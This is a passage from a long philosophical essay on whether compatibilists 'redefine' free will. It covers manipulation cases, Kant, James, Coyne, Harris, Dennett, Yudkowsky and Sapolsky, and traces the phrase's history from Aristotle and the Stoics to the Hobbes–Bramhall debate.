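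McKenna concedes more than compatibilists usually do. He agrees that manipulation cases should make an undecided person somewhat more inclined to incompatibilism, and he disagrees with writers such as Dennett who make compatibilism sound like common sense. But Ann's case also counts, in favour of compatibilism, and Pereboom admits that denying her responsibility is a disadvantage of his view. McKenna also argues that our judgements about people like Ann deserve more weight, because we learned to use the idea of responsibility among people like her and not among people whom neuroscientists control by radio. This argument seems right about Plum but helps less with Ernie, who apart from his first moments has lived as ordinary a life as anyone.

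But the intuition that Ernie is not responsible is also weaker. Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, tells the story without Diana. John and Mary use contraception properly, it fails, and they decide to keep the baby, Ernie. The world is deterministic, and thirty years later he acts just as he does in Mele's story. Fischer thinks that Ernie may well be responsible, and that it would make no difference if somebody had a plan for him at the beginning. Kearns, in *Aborting the zygote argument* (2012), distinguishes four ways of understanding Mele's argument and concludes that it does not threaten compatibilism on any of them.

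An incompatibilist can reverse Fischer's comparison. If Diana makes no difference, and Ernie is not responsible when she makes him, then he is also not responsible when he comes about by accident. Both sides agree that the cases are alike, and each starts from the case it feels more certain about. It may also matter that Ernie commits a murder. If Diana had assembled Maya to one day take a job in another city, many people would probably find this creepy without concluding that the decision was not Maya's.

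Mickelson, who earlier published as Demetriou, suggests instead that Ernie's trouble is constitutive luck, which is luck in what one is like to begin with. On this view, the problem is that he did not create himself, and the deterministic laws are irrelevant. If that is right, the story supports scepticism about free will rather than the view that determinism takes it away, because nobody in an indeterministic world creates herself from nothing either. A libertarian such as Kane would answer that undetermined choices at least let a person add something to her character that a designer like Diana could not have planned, but this answer brings back the problem of luck.

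## What is wrong with redefining free will, according to the critics?

Manipulation arguments try to describe a person who meets a definition of free will based on control but is not free. Many critics have a more basic objection, that compatibilists give the name "free will" to something else. John Bramhall, an Anglican bishop, said much the same about Hobbes's idea of liberty in the seventeenth century. The best-known complaints since then come from Immanuel Kant and William James.

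### The turnspit

In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant asks how a thief can be free. By the law of causality, the theft is the necessary result of earlier causes, but according to the moral law the thief ought to have left it undone, which implies that he could have. Kant rejects the easy answer that an effect is free whenever the cause that determines it lies inside the thing that acts, calling it "a wretched subterfuge" and a "petty word-jugglery". People talk this way about a projectile in free flight, which nothing outside is pushing any longer, and about a clock, which moves its own hands. On this definition, a man's actions are free because his own ideas and desires cause them.

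Kant argues that if the past determines our actions, we aren't free, because we have no power over the past. If earlier states determined a theft, and still earlier states determined those, then the thief acted from causes that were no longer in his power, whether they were inside or outside him and whether they were instincts or products of reason. Kant adds that even a being that owed its existence to nothing else would be unfree if its own past states determined what it did next. He is willing to call causation by one's own ideas "psychological freedom", but he thinks it no better than the freedom of a turnspit, a device that turns roasting meat by itself once wound up.

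This is close to van Inwagen's thought that the past is not up to us. But according to Pereboom's *Kant on Free Will* (2025), Kant did not think that freedom as such requires the ability to do otherwise. For Kant, God can only do what is best but is still free, because nothing earlier determines what God does. Kant objects that a person whose past determines her is not the source of her actions in the way morality requires.

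A compatibilist will say that Maya is very unlike a turnspit, because the turnspit keeps turning after the meat has burnt, whereas Maya would have declined the job if her father had fallen ill that afternoon. Kant anticipated this reply and says it makes no difference whether reason is among the causes. The compatibilist thinks it is decisive. Calling the compatibilist's answer a play on words doesn't help to decide who is right, because the accusation holds only if Kant's argument has already shown that the difference between Maya and the turnspit doesn't matter.

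Kant's own solution is no closer to what most people have in mind. He held that causal necessity applies to people only as they appear in time, and that the same people, as they are in themselves, are free. On this view, someone who knew all a man's motives and circumstances could predict his conduct as reliably as an eclipse, yet the man would still be free. Saunders and Williams, in *Practical Grounds for Freedom*, quote Allen Wood's remark that Kant wanted to show "the compatibility of compatibilism and incompatibilism". Kant admitted that his solution was very difficult but doubted that any other was easier.

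Kant also objected that redefining free will lacks candour. The English chemist and philosopher Joseph Priestley was a determinist who concluded that repentance is absurd. Kant thought Priestley was wrong, but praised him above those who deny freedom in fact and keep it "in words only".

### The quagmire

James's main complaint in his 1884 lecture *The Dilemma Of Determinism* was that "soft" determinists lacked candour. Earlier determinists spoke frankly of necessity and the bondage of the will, he said, but the soft determinists of his own day avoided such words and called their doctrine freedom. James called this "a quagmire of evasion". By freedom, the soft determinist may mean acting without external constraint, acting rightly, or going along with the law of the whole universe. People are obviously sometimes free in each of these senses and sometimes not, so there is nothing to argue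 about. The "issue of fact and not of words" is whether anything could have happened other than what did. James complained that writers who spend whole chapters on "true" freedom often settle this issue in a single clause.

James therefore avoided the word "freedom" and spoke of determinism, indeterminism and chance. In his example, he can walk home from his lecture by Divinity Avenue or Oxford Street. Suppose he takes Divinity Avenue, and the powers governing the universe then wipe out ten minutes and put him back at the door of the hall. Everything else is the same, as in van Inwagen's replays, but this time he takes Oxford Street. A determinist has to say that one of the two walks was always impossible. James thinks nobody looking at the two universes from outside could tell which. He uses the example to show that chance is not a kind of madness, but it also shows that one can state the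 issue without mentioning freedom.

The accusation applies to anyone who calls necessity "freedom" and hopes to avoid questions about the necessity, but not to a compatibilist who says openly that the past may have settled Maya's answer before she was born and then explains why she still accepted freely. Contemporary compatibilists usually say this, and some have spent much of their careers on the Consequence Argument.

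James's concern also differed from Kant's. Saunders and Williams report that in his later lectures on pragmatism, James thought the belief in free will mattered because it allowed for real novelty, and so for the hope that the world might improve. He did not think moral responsibility was at stake in practice, since instinct and utility were enough to keep up praise and blame. A compatibilist could accept his view of praise and blame and still disagree with him about hope.

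### Semantic tricks

In 1987 the American philosopher Wallace Matson called compatibilism "the most flabbergasting instance of the fallacy of changing the subject" in the history of sophistry. "Changing the subject" has been the standard phrase for the charge ever since.

The most persistent recent advocate of this charge is Jerry Coyne, an American evolutionary biologist who has written about free will for years on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. In *Plain talk about free will from a physicist* (2016), he says that most people think of free will as a ghost in the machine that could have chosen differently in exactly the same circumstances, and that physics leaves no room for this. He says compatibilists agree, but instead of saying that free will does not exist, they redefine it as the absence of constraint by other people, or as the complexity of a brain that processes many inputs before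 it produces a decision. Since these definitions often conflict, he asks which one is right. In *Why free-will compatibilists are like creationists* (2015), he had already called compatibilism "merely a semantic trick" and complained that it distracts people from determinism and its implications for criminal justice.

Compatibilists disagree with one another. Frankfurt's theory and Fischer and Ravizza's, for example, differ about the addict who is delighted with his addiction. But libertarians disagree just as much about whether free choices involve competing efforts, a special kind of causation, or no cause at all. Philosophers normally have conflicting theories of the same thing, so these disagreements don't show that anyone has replaced free will with something else.

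The Australian philosopher Russell Blackford turned the accusation of strange usage against Coyne when they discussed whether a bystander can save a drowning child. According to Blackford, quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *Brother Blackford responds to me about free will* (2012), people who say "I could have saved the child" mean roughly that they were on the spot and had the necessary strength, skill and equipment. They may also mean that no phobia or gunman was stopping them. They do not mean that they could have saved the child if every atom had been in the same place. If Coyne means this, Blackford argues, he is the one using "can" in a special sense.

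Sam Harris, an American writer trained in neuroscience, made the charge famous with his short book *Free Will* (2012). He summed up compatibilism as the claim that "a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings". According to *Book Review*, an online discussion of the book, he also accuses compatibilists of ignoring the problem, defining free will in a way that people don't, and resembling theologians.

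In a long reply, *Reflections on "Free Will"*, Dennett (2014) describes Harris's book as in effect a political tract against an idea that Harris finds morally pernicious. He argues that Harris is guessing about what ordinary people mean by free will, and that even if the guess is right, people might have mistaken beliefs about something real. Most people once believed that the sun went round the earth, and nobody concluded from their mistake that there was no sun. In the abstract of the journal version, *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"*, Dennett (2017) says that his own model of free will grounds a kind of responsibility that justifies praise and blame, reward and punishment.

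In *The Marionette's Lament*, Harris (2014) replied that he and Dennett seemed to disagree even about "the very nature of our disagreement", and he compared Dennett to someone who tells believers in Atlantis that they are really thinking of Sicily. He seems to be right about the disagreement, because he wants to know whether something most people believe about themselves is true, while Dennett wants to know whether people have the kind of control that makes them responsible. Most people could have a false belief about their choices and still be responsible for them.

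### "My redefinition"

Yudkowsky is unusual in admitting that he redefines free will. He avoids the phrase because "the other person doesn't know about my redefinition". The comments under *The Ultimate Source* include a long exchange from 2008 with Kip Werking, who had written a draft paper about the cognitive biases that lead people to believe in free will.

Werking objects that Yudkowsky's definition is boring because it picks out something that "nobody ever doubted" people have. He also thinks it misses why people wanted free will. For him, free will was supposed to be the power that solves the problem that circumstances outside our control fixed our whole lives before we were born. If an alien had created him five seconds ago with a desire to pick up an apple, and he now picked it up, he would have local control over the apple, but he argues that nobody would describe this as a marvellous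 power and call it free will. Werking admits that this is something of a straw man, but insists that people have talked about the problem of a fixed life since the Greeks, and that the idea of free will was meant to protect them from it.

Yudkowsky takes the complaint about boredom as a compliment: "Hooray, I made it add up to normality!" He wants to save the feeling of freedom, and he thinks moral responsibility is a separate question that needs its own arguments. He also rejects Werking's comparison of belief in free will with belief in God, because people do choose, even if choice may not work the way they think. His answer about the alien is much like Dennett's about puppeteers and hypnotists. He says people fear the alien as a new agent with a huge advantage and perhaps further plans, and determinism is nothing like that.

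They then argue about the word "before". Yudkowsky says that a person's life is determined given the past, but was not written before she was born, because her decisions are part of what writes it. Werking points out that "fixed" can mean that something becomes fixed at a certain time, or just that it is fixed, and he needs only the second meaning. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws allow only one future, whenever it is supposed to have become fixed. Yudkowsky replies that one could equally say that the past is fixed fifty years after a person is born. He also repeats his point about the rescuer's parents, that the past affects what a person does only through what she is now.

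Werking's argument seems stronger here. Even if Maya's past affects her choice only through her present state, she may have had no say over that state. Nor is the past a fair comparison, because nobody hopes to have a say over it. On the history of the term, however, he relies on his impression of what people have worried about. He says he has no data and suggests large surveys of how people use the phrase.

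Other readers noted that "free will" also has an everyday use. One pointed out that a contract may be void if a person did not sign it of her own free will, which has little to do with escaping fate. Another asked what "of my own free will" adds to "I chose". Yudkowsky answered that it usually adds that nobody threatened or bribed the speaker. A judge would want to know roughly the same thing about Maya's letter.

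### Five accusations

Between them, the critics make at least five different accusations against compatibilists, and a given compatibilist might deserve one and not the others.

Harris and Coyne accuse compatibilists of misreporting what people mean by "free will". Evidence for this would have to show how ordinary speakers, and perhaps earlier writers, use the phrase. Neither of them offers much, and the survey results are disputed. The accusation applies only to someone who claims to be reporting the phrase's meaning, so it doesn't apply to Yudkowsky, who says he is changing it.

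Matson accuses compatibilists of answering a different question from the one that was asked. To establish this, a critic must say what the question was and show that the compatibilist's answer does not address it. If the question is whether both of James's walks were possible, saying that he would have acted for reasons on either walk does not answer it. But if the question is whether the thief deserves blame, a compatibilist who says that he does, because he understood the reasons against stealing and could respond to them, has addressed it. Kant thinks her answer is wrong, but giving a wrong answer is different from changing the subject, and people who dislike an answer easily confuse the two.

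Werking complains that compatibilists define free will as something whose existence nobody ever doubted. Even committed sceptics do agree that people deliberate and often do what they want, but they doubt whether this is enough for anyone to deserve blame. A compatibilist who merely defines free will as deliberation and declares that it exists has therefore proved nothing of interest, while one who argues that deliberation of the right kind is enough for desert is defending a claim that many people reject. Most people are also confident that they have free will, so a definition isn't obviously faulty because it implies that free will is common.

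Critics also accuse compatibilists of borrowing the prestige of an old word, which would make their definitions persuasive in Stevenson's sense. In his 1938 article on the subject, Stevenson imagined a community in which "cultured" at first meant only widely read and acquainted with the arts. People admired such knowledge, so the word became a compliment. Then someone who cared little for book learning announced that the real meaning of culture was imaginative sensitivity. He was trying to transfer the admiration from one quality to another, not correcting a mistake about the word. Stevenson noticed that the words "real" and "true" often signal such definitions, and he quoted a scene from a novel by Aldous Huxley in which a character mocks the phrase "true freedom".

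James had made nearly the same diagnosis half a century earlier. He called "freedom" a "eulogistic" word, whose pleasant associations had so overshadowed its meaning that both sides claimed it. Stern says in *Round Kant or Through Him?* that James gave up the word because he thought soft determinists had taken it over.

To support the accusation, a critic has to show that the word "free" gets its force from the old meaning, and that people would withdraw their approval if they understood the new one. One can test this by describing a case without the word. Suppose someone tells Maya's father that she weighed the reasons carefully, that nobody threatened her, that she would have stayed if he had been ill, and that the state of the world a century ago had already settled what she would do. If he still feels entitled to reproach her for breaking a promise, his reproach does not depend on the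 word. If the last detail makes him feel he is not entitled to, the critic has a point. Stevenson did not think persuasive definitions were always objectionable, since there may be good reasons to admire imaginative sensitivity. But whoever proposes one should give those reasons rather than rely on the word.

Yudkowsky would pass this test more easily than most, because he hardly uses the phrase "free will". He does admit to some pride in having saved the words, and says he wants to rescue them because what people fear when they fear having no free will is not the case. He is trying to change how people feel about determinism, though he gives his reasons.

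### Comfort

Critics also accuse compatibilists of believing what they find comforting. Coyne wrote in 2012 that most of their definitions were "face-saving devices designed to prop up our feeling of autonomy". In 2016 he suggested that many compatibilists wanted to keep "the Little People" from finding out about determinism, much as some atheists think that ordinary people need religion. Stewart-Williams (2025) asked in *The Problem of Free Will, Part 2* whether compatibilism is a dodge by people who have stopped believing in free will but won't admit it.

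An accusation about motives requires evidence about particular people. Coyne offers some by naming writers, including Dennett, who have said that society needs some concept of free will. He also cites a 2008 experiment in which students cheated more after reading a passage in favour of determinism, though he notes that two later attempts failed to reproduce the result. The only evidence on the other side is testimony. In *Brother Blackford criticizes my take on free will* (Why Evolution Is True, 2012), Blackford calls the suggestion "overly cynical" and says that his own leaning towards compatibilism is sincere. In *More on free will from Jerry Coyne* (Metamagician3000, 2012), he adds that he gets upset only when people dismiss such work as changing the subject or compare it to theology.

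But even a full confession would not settle anything about free will. If a compatibilist's private letters showed that she defined free will by responsiveness to reasons because determinism kept her awake at night, her definition would still fit ordinary usage as well as before, and her reply to Kant would be just as good or bad. The letters would only be a reason to check her arguments more carefully. Coyne himself says that if giving up free will has bad effects on society, this has no bearing on whether free will exists. By the same reasoning, the comfort that compatibilism brings is no evidence against it.

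The accusation would also apply to many of compatibilism's opponents. James told his audience that he could not prove the will was free, and invited them to assume it was and act accordingly. According to Pereboom, Kant held that no theoretical evidence could establish that we are free, but that we are justified in believing it because we need to think of ourselves as subject to moral obligation. Some people may also find it comforting to deny free will, because it relieves them of guilt or because they hope it will make prisons more humane. Harris and Coyne both think giving up the traditional idea would do a lot of good, and this doesn't count against their arguments either.

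### A bar for neurons

Incompatibilists can redefine free will too. The most discussed recent example is Robert Sapolsky, a neuroscientist at Stanford University, who argues in *Determined* (2023) that there is no free will. He writes that free will can exist only if the actions of neurons are "completely uninfluenced" by every uncontrollable factor that came before. He also challenges the reader to show him a neuron that is a causeless cause.

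In *Determined*, a review of Sapolsky's book of the same name, Fischer points out that a neuron firing without a cause would not be enough for free will, just as a radon atom's decay is not. The more charitable reading is that Sapolsky thinks free will requires indeterminism by definition. In that case he needs no argument against compatibilism, and Fischer finds none in the book. Quillette's *Robert Sapolsky Is Wrong* (2023) asks why he wrote a book instead of a sentence if what is determined simply can't be free. *Robert Sapolsky is simply not talking about compatibilism*, an online essay, compares the book to a 500-page attack on vegetarianism in which every chapter shows that animals feel pain.

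Sapolsky's condition is much stronger than indeterminism. An undetermined choice can still have influences, as when Maya's love for her father makes it likely, but not certain, that she will stay. Such a choice may be free on Kane's and Balaguer's theories, but it is not free by Sapolsky's standard, because Maya did not choose to have this father or to grow up loving him. His definition therefore excludes the libertarians' free will as well.

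In 2025 the philosophy journal *Teorema* published five papers on Robert Sapolsky's *Determined*, together with his reply. In *Book symposium on Robert Sapolsky's Determined*, the guest editor, Zamora Bonilla (2025), describes his own paper as the most sympathetic of the five to the denial of free will. Two of the other papers accuse Sapolsky of getting the meaning of "free will" wrong.

Vonasch, Danielson and Mele (2025), in *What Does "Free Will" Mean?*, think that Sapolsky sets the bar for free will absurdly high. Mele had complained in 2014 that some scientists did this in a different way, by requiring an immaterial soul, and Sapolsky replied in his book that his own bar "is neither absurd nor too high". The three had always taken it for granted that factors outside our control influence everything we do, and this had never made them doubt that people have free will. Most respondents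 to a survey they report agreed with them. They conclude that what Sapolsky calls free will does not exist, and that its absence is entirely compatible with the existence of free will.

Balaguer tests Sapolsky's definition by imagining someone who says that things she learned from her mother influenced her decision, but that she made it of her own free will. If free will were what Sapolsky says it is, she would be contradicting herself, like a man who claims to be a married bachelor. But she clearly isn't. Balaguer calls what Sapolsky disproves "Sapolsky-freedom". He says that nobody worth listening to has ever believed in it, and that nobody should want it, because the preferences and deliberations of a person who had it would not influence her decisions.

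The test works against Sapolsky but would work less well against someone who defines free will as freedom from determination. Suppose Maya says that the past and the laws of nature settled what she would do, but that she did it of her own free will. Compatibilists find this consistent, while many other people feel that something is wrong with it, so the example alone doesn't decide the matter.

Balaguer approves of Sapolsky's method of choosing a definition and then arguing that nothing meets it. He thinks philosophers would do better to name each kind of freedom separately and ask which ones we have. He objects only to Sapolsky's calling this kind "free will", which is Stevenson's complaint applied to a sceptic. A person who hears on good scientific authority that there is no free will is likely to think she has lost something she believed in. If scientists have refuted only Sapolsky-freedom,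 she has lost nothing, and the announcement gets its force from a meaning that Sapolsky isn't using.

Sapolsky (2025), in *In defense of our lives as biological machines*, answers that ordinary intuitions are a poor test. People judge pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others differently when a robot does the pushing, and people in the seventeenth century viewed slavery differently from people in the twenty-first. He adds that his own intuitions would probably not help him understand why a carburettor is broken.

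These are good reasons not to trust popular opinion about morals or carburettors, but the dispute was about the meaning of a phrase. Most seventeenth-century defenders of slavery were wrong to think it permissible, but they knew what the word "slavery" meant. Someone who knows nothing about engines still knows what it means for one to be broken, and could rightly object if a mechanic told him that an engine is broken whenever anything has influenced it. Ordinary speakers may be wrong about whether they have free will, but unless "free will" is a technical term, it is hard to see what besides usage could make them wrong about what it means.

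Sapolsky also says that Balaguer's version of his definition is slightly too broad, because it refers to any event in the history of the universe, whereas Sapolsky means only the events that made a person who she is at that moment. He doesn't count a closed ice cream shop as a lack of free will, for example. The correction seems fair, but it doesn't help him with Balaguer's sentence, because what a woman learned from her mother clearly helped make her who she is.

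He is on stronger ground when he gives his reasons for the definition. He agrees that people consciously choose, can foresee the likely results, and often act without coercion. He even agrees that Balaguer is free in Hume's sense when Balaguer picks chocolate over vanilla. But he thinks that he and his critics are "focusing on different free wills", and that his is the one by which we judge people's lives. A man may be free to choose chocolate, but he had no control over his hormones that morning, his childhood, his genes or the culture of his ancestors, which all helped make him someone who wants it.

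This is the old demand that a person be the source of what she is, which Galen Strawson also makes, and a compatibilist can't dismiss it as a misuse of words. But Sapolsky now has to show that when people blame a thief, they assume that he chose his own desires, or at least that their blame would be unfair unless he had. His definition of free will doesn't support either claim about blame.

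## Did "free will" originally mean freedom from causes?

Redefining a term means replacing a meaning it already had. Critics who say that compatibilists have redefined free will therefore seem committed to the historical claim that the phrase first meant a power that determinism would rule out, and that compatibilists later gave it a weaker meaning. Kip Werking relied on something like this claim when he told Yudkowsky that people had worried since the Greeks about their lives being fixed.

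English speakers took the phrase "free will" from Christian theology, where it translated the Latin *liberum arbitrium*, "free choice" or "free decision". The Greek philosophers who first argued about choice and fate asked instead which things are *eph' hêmin*, "up to us", which Latin writers translated as *in nostra potestate*, "in our power".

### Up to us

Aristotle, in the fourth century BCE, thought that a person acts voluntarily when the action originates in her and she knows the circumstances. Maya's acceptance meets both conditions, since nobody moved her hand and she knew what she was signing. One sentence in his *Nicomachean Ethics* seems to add a further condition. In Harris Rackham's 1926 translation, whenever we are free to do something we are also free not to do it, and whenever we are "able to say No" we can also say yes. Pierre Destrée and Sarah Broadie use this sentence as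 evidence that Aristotle thought our choices were undetermined, and Broadie calls him a "proto-indeterminist".

Susanne Bobzien (2014), in *Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics 1113b7-8 and free choice*, objects that the Greek passage contains no word for "saying" or "no". Its second half literally reads "where to not, also to yes", and Aristotle may have meant only that where not acting is up to us, so is acting. Even Rackham's version doesn't imply that choices are undetermined. It may be up to Maya whether she says yes or no even if her character and deliberation determine her answer.

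Bobzien and Broadie agree that Aristotle knew of no debate between determinism and free choice. He did notice a related problem. He called a man "the father of his actions", and if a man's character produces his actions, he may seem unable to act differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle answered that the man's earlier choices helped form his character. But those choices came from the character he had then, so the same problem applies to them.

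### A swerve and a push

Epicurus, who died about fifty years after Aristotle, did worry about determinism. He held that everything consists of atoms moving in a void, and he feared people would infer that an endless chain of earlier causes had settled whatever they did. As the historian Michael Frede explains in *A Free Will* (2011), conditions that had always been in place would then have made it inevitable that Maya would exist, want what she wants and answer the offer as she did, and she would have had no part in bringing those conditions about. This is very close to van Inwagen's argument. Epicurus avoided the conclusion by saying that atoms sometimes swerve without a cause.

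Many readers have thought that the swerve was supposed to explain free choice, as if Maya accepted because an atom in her mind had swerved. Frede thinks Epicurus wanted only to show that the world is not deterministic, so that determinism does not threaten our actions. Bobzien gives the swerve a larger role in Epicurus's psychology. According to *Determinism and Freedom* (Powers 2023), a review of her collected papers, she thinks it allows people to change their characters gradually, so that they are not just products of their natural constitution and their surroundings. The swerve does not give anyone a free choice between alternatives on either reading. The evidence is thin, and comes mostly from a poem by Epicurus's Roman follower Lucretius. So Werking was right that some Greeks feared a fixed life, but it doesn't follow that they defined freedom as an exemption from causes.

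Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens later in the third century BCE, accepted what Epicurus had feared, that every event has earlier causes. Like other Stoics, he also held that the whole chain of causes carries out the plan of a providential god. He still thought that many of our actions are up to us, and he explained why with an example preserved by Cicero and Aulus Gellius. When someone pushes a cylinder on sloping ground, the push starts it moving, but it keeps rolling because of its shape. A cone would move differently after the same push. In the same way, the job offer starts Maya thinking, but she accepts because of what she is like. For Chrysippus, her action is up to her because it comes about through her.

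Bobzien argues that for centuries ancient philosophers asked how a person in a deterministic world could be the proper cause of an action, rather than something other causes push along. Chrysippus's cylinder analogy is a good answer to that question, even though, as a sceptic will point out, the cylinder did not choose its shape. The analogy gives a rough control definition of what is up to us, and it is more than 2,200 years old, although Chrysippus did not call it free will.

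### The first free wills

Frede finds no trace of a free will in Greek literature from Homer until long after Aristotle. The scholar W. D. Ross noticed that Aristotle never mentions one, but concluded that Aristotle "shared the plain man's belief in free will" and had not thought about it carefully enough. Frede thinks that Ross confused two beliefs. The ordinary one is that we are sometimes responsible for what we do, because nobody forces us and we want or choose to do it. The belief in a free will is part of a philosophical theory that tries to explain the ordinary one. Christianity spread the theory so widely that people stopped seeing the difference between the two beliefs.

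According to Frede, the theory began with Epictetus, a Stoic who was born a slave and taught around 100 CE. The Greek word for freedom, *eleutheria*, was originally a political term for the status of a man who was not a slave and did not live under a tyrant. Epictetus applied it to *prohairesis*, the ability to choose. On this account, as Bobzien (2012) summarises it in a review of Frede's book, the will is free when its choices are rational and wise and no outside circumstances can thwart them. This mattered to people who believed that uncaring planetary gods ruled their part of the world and might make a good life impossible.

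The Stoics thought that such a will was compatible with fate, but their idea is not the modern compatibilist one either, because most people would fail to meet their standard. Maya is sober and nobody has threatened her, but if she is choosing out of vanity, Epictetus would not think her will free.

Alexander of Aphrodisias, who wrote commentaries on Aristotle around 200 CE, attacked the Stoics in his book *On Fate*. On the usual interpretation, he held that an action is up to us only if we could have chosen either to do it or not in exactly the same circumstances. Frede and Bobzien think this is the first indeterminist idea of free will, and Frede finds it in no other ancient author. Bobzien argues that it could not have appeared before the second century CE, because it depended on several unrelated developments among Aristotle's commentators, the Platonists and the later Stoics.

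Determinists held the earliest notion of free will that Frede can identify, and the indeterminist notion appeared roughly a century later, in an attack on them. If this history is right, the critics are wrong about which notion came first.

Some scholars dispute this history. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Theory of Action and the Capacity of Doing Otherwise* challenges the usual interpretation of Alexander. On this reading, he thought reason determines what a person does, and she can do otherwise in the sense that reason lets her act differently than she would if she just followed external circumstances. If so, he was closer to Chrysippus than he believed. Carlo Natali, in Argumenta (2025), still reads Alexander as an indeterminist but connects him more closely with Aristotle, who thought an effect may depend on its cause without the cause making it necessary.

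Before Frede, Albrecht Dihle had traced our idea of the will to Augustine, two centuries after Alexander. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that Dihle and Frede were each looking for a rather specific concept, and that Plato and Aristotle have plenty of discussion of how people control their choices more generally. The University of Pittsburgh's description of *What Is Up to Us?*, a volume on the ancient debate, similarly says that the ancient problem and ours are "fundamentally the same". So when the idea of free will appeared depends on what one counts as free will, which is what compatibilists and their opponents disagree about.

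### Free choice and grace

Augustine, who became a bishop in Roman North Africa and died in 430, wrote a book on *liberum arbitrium*, or free choice. He used free choice to explain how there could be evil in a world made by a good God, blaming it on creatures who misuse their freedom. He also believed that the fall of the first human beings had corrupted the will, so that only God's grace could save anyone. He therefore valued the power to choose less than a "true freedom" in which grace has brought a person's will into line with the good.

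Augustine says that nothing outside the will determines its choices. But he does not explicitly rule out Chrysippus's view that a person's own psychology determines them, and scholars still disagree about whether Augustine was a libertarian or a compatibilist. Frede argues that Augustine's idea of free will came mainly from the Stoics, and that the sheer act of will that Dihle attributed to him was not central to his thinking.

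Scholars disagree about Thomas Aquinas in much the same way, but not about John Duns Scotus, who died in 1308. Scotus held that nothing but the will is the total cause of its willing, and that at the very instant when a person wills one thing, she could will another. This is about as strong a freedom as a modern libertarian could want. On his view, Maya could have willed to decline at the very instant she willed to accept.

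Augustine's phrase thus had at least two respectable interpretations by the end of the Middle Ages, one of them compatibilist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of the major philosophers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries were compatibilists. Spinoza, Reid and Kant were the clear exceptions.

### The bishop and the philosopher

In 1645 the Marquess of Newcastle invited Hobbes and Bramhall to discuss liberty at his house in Paris, and afterwards asked them to put their views in writing. Neither meant to publish, but somebody printed Hobbes's paper without his permission in 1654. Bramhall replied in 1655, Hobbes answered him in 1656, and Bramhall published the last reply in 1658. By then each was accusing the other of not knowing what "liberty" meant.

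Hobbes, the compatibilist in his dispute with Bramhall, was the one who complained of a new meaning. In *The English Works of Thomas Hobbes of Malmesbury*, he says that neither the ancient philosophers nor the first Christians ever mentioned free will, and that theologians of the Roman Church introduced it. Bramhall replied drily in *Castigations of Mr. Hobbes His Last Animadversions* that the ancients had perhaps never mentioned it "in English". He cited Aristotle on choice and said that nearly every Church Father discussed the subject. He also quoted Calvin's complaint that the Greek name for it was even more arrogant than the Latin one. Frede's and Bobzien's work, if correct, supports Hobbes on Aristotle and Bramhall on the Church Fathers.

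Hobbes rejected the phrase "free will". In *Leviathan* he listed it with "round quadrangle" as an example of words without meaning. He defended only a definition of liberty as the absence of external impediments, which he claimed agreed with ordinary English. Bramhall objected that on this definition a hawk is at liberty to fly when someone has plucked her wings but not when someone has tied them. Hobbes accepted this, and replied that English speakers would say a plucked hawk cannot fly, not that she lacks the liberty to. He added that people say a bird released from a cage has been "set at liberty" and an unblocked river has recovered its "free course".

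Bramhall thought that the word "liberty" had several senses, and said that he meant liberty from necessity, not the liberty from sin, oppression or servitude that he found in the Bible. Bees make honey and spiders make webs without anyone forcing them, but he argued that they don't choose to, because their nature allows them only one course. He thought that a person doesn't choose either if something has already settled what she will do. He compared her to the most junior student at a Cambridge dining table, who may "choose" between the smallest portion and nothing. Hobbes answered that in defining liberty this way, Bramhall was assuming what he had to prove. Bramhall replied that he was only stating the question.

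They also argued about a definition that Bramhall said most philosophers and theologians accepted, on which a free agent is one who, when everything needed to produce an effect is present, is still able not to produce it. Hobbes called this a contradiction, since the agent's will is one of the things needed. Bramhall replied that the definition leaves out the act of willing, so a man with pen, ink, paper, a desk and leisure has everything he needs to write and yet might not write. Hobbes said that such a man has everything he needs to write *if he will*, which is not the same as having everything he needs. The definition is contradictory if it counts the act of willing among the things needed, as Hobbes assumed, but not if it leaves that act out, as Bramhall intended. On either reading, they still disagree about whether something determines what the man wills.

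*Experience and Definitions in the Hobbes-Bramhall Debate on Liberty* (Jayasekera, 2025) argues that the quarrel came from a deeper disagreement about definitions. Hobbes thought that a good definition puts into words the idea that speakers already have, so anyone can check it by reflecting on what he means when he calls an action free. Bramhall thought that a definition should capture the nature of the thing, which ordinary people may be wrong about. He said that an ordinary person, asked whether people on the other side of the earth have their heads upwards or downwards, will say downwards. Hobbes replied that this person understands the word, since he means "towards heaven" by "upwards", and will correct his answer once he learns that the earth is round.

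Hobbes and Bramhall thus each claimed the received sense of "liberty", but they took it from different people. Hobbes appealed to "the common people in the markets", while Bramhall wanted to keep the terms of the Schools, the medieval theologians and their successors. Bramhall said that only false prophets and seditious orators relied on the ideas of the vulgar. He mocked Thomas Leaver, who had put logic into plain English and called the subject of a proposition the "Foreset" and the predicate the "Backset".

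Hobbes admitted that the common people could not settle the dispute. According to him, everyone agrees that a man is free to do what he wills, but the common people have never thought about whether he is free to will it. If so, neither Hobbes nor Bramhall contradicted ordinary usage.

### Of one's own free will

The phrase "of one's own free will" is older than their quarrel. In the King James Bible of 1611, a Persian king decrees that Israelites may leave if they are "minded of their own freewill to go up to Jerusalem" (Ezra 7:13). He means that they may go if they want to and that nobody will make them, and he is not making a claim about causation. This is much the same as the ordinary belief that Frede distinguished from philosophical theories of free will.

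Courts use the phrase in a similar way. When relatives dispute a dead woman's will, the judge considers whether anyone bullied or deceived her and whether she understood what she was signing, but does not hear evidence from physicists. In *Hall v Hall*, an English case from 1868, the judge said that the person making a will "may be led but not driven". A daughter may therefore persuade her mother to leave her the house, and the mother still acts freely, although the persuasion helped to cause her decision.

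Compatibilists can fairly cite this usage against anyone who says they invented their meaning, but it doesn't prove that they are right about free will in general. An incompatibilist can say that courts assume people are normally able to choose otherwise and ask only whether something interfered on this occasion. A compatibilist will want evidence that courts assume anything so strong, and court practice doesn't provide it. Bramhall would have said that the courts are concerned with liberty from violence, which he had set aside at the start.

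So "free will" probably didn't originally mean freedom from causes. It didn't originally mean what modern compatibilists mean by it either, because Epictetus thought only the wise had free will. But learned people have used the term in an indeterminist sense for many centuries, so a compatibilist can't dismiss that sense as a recent misunderstanding by neuroscientists.

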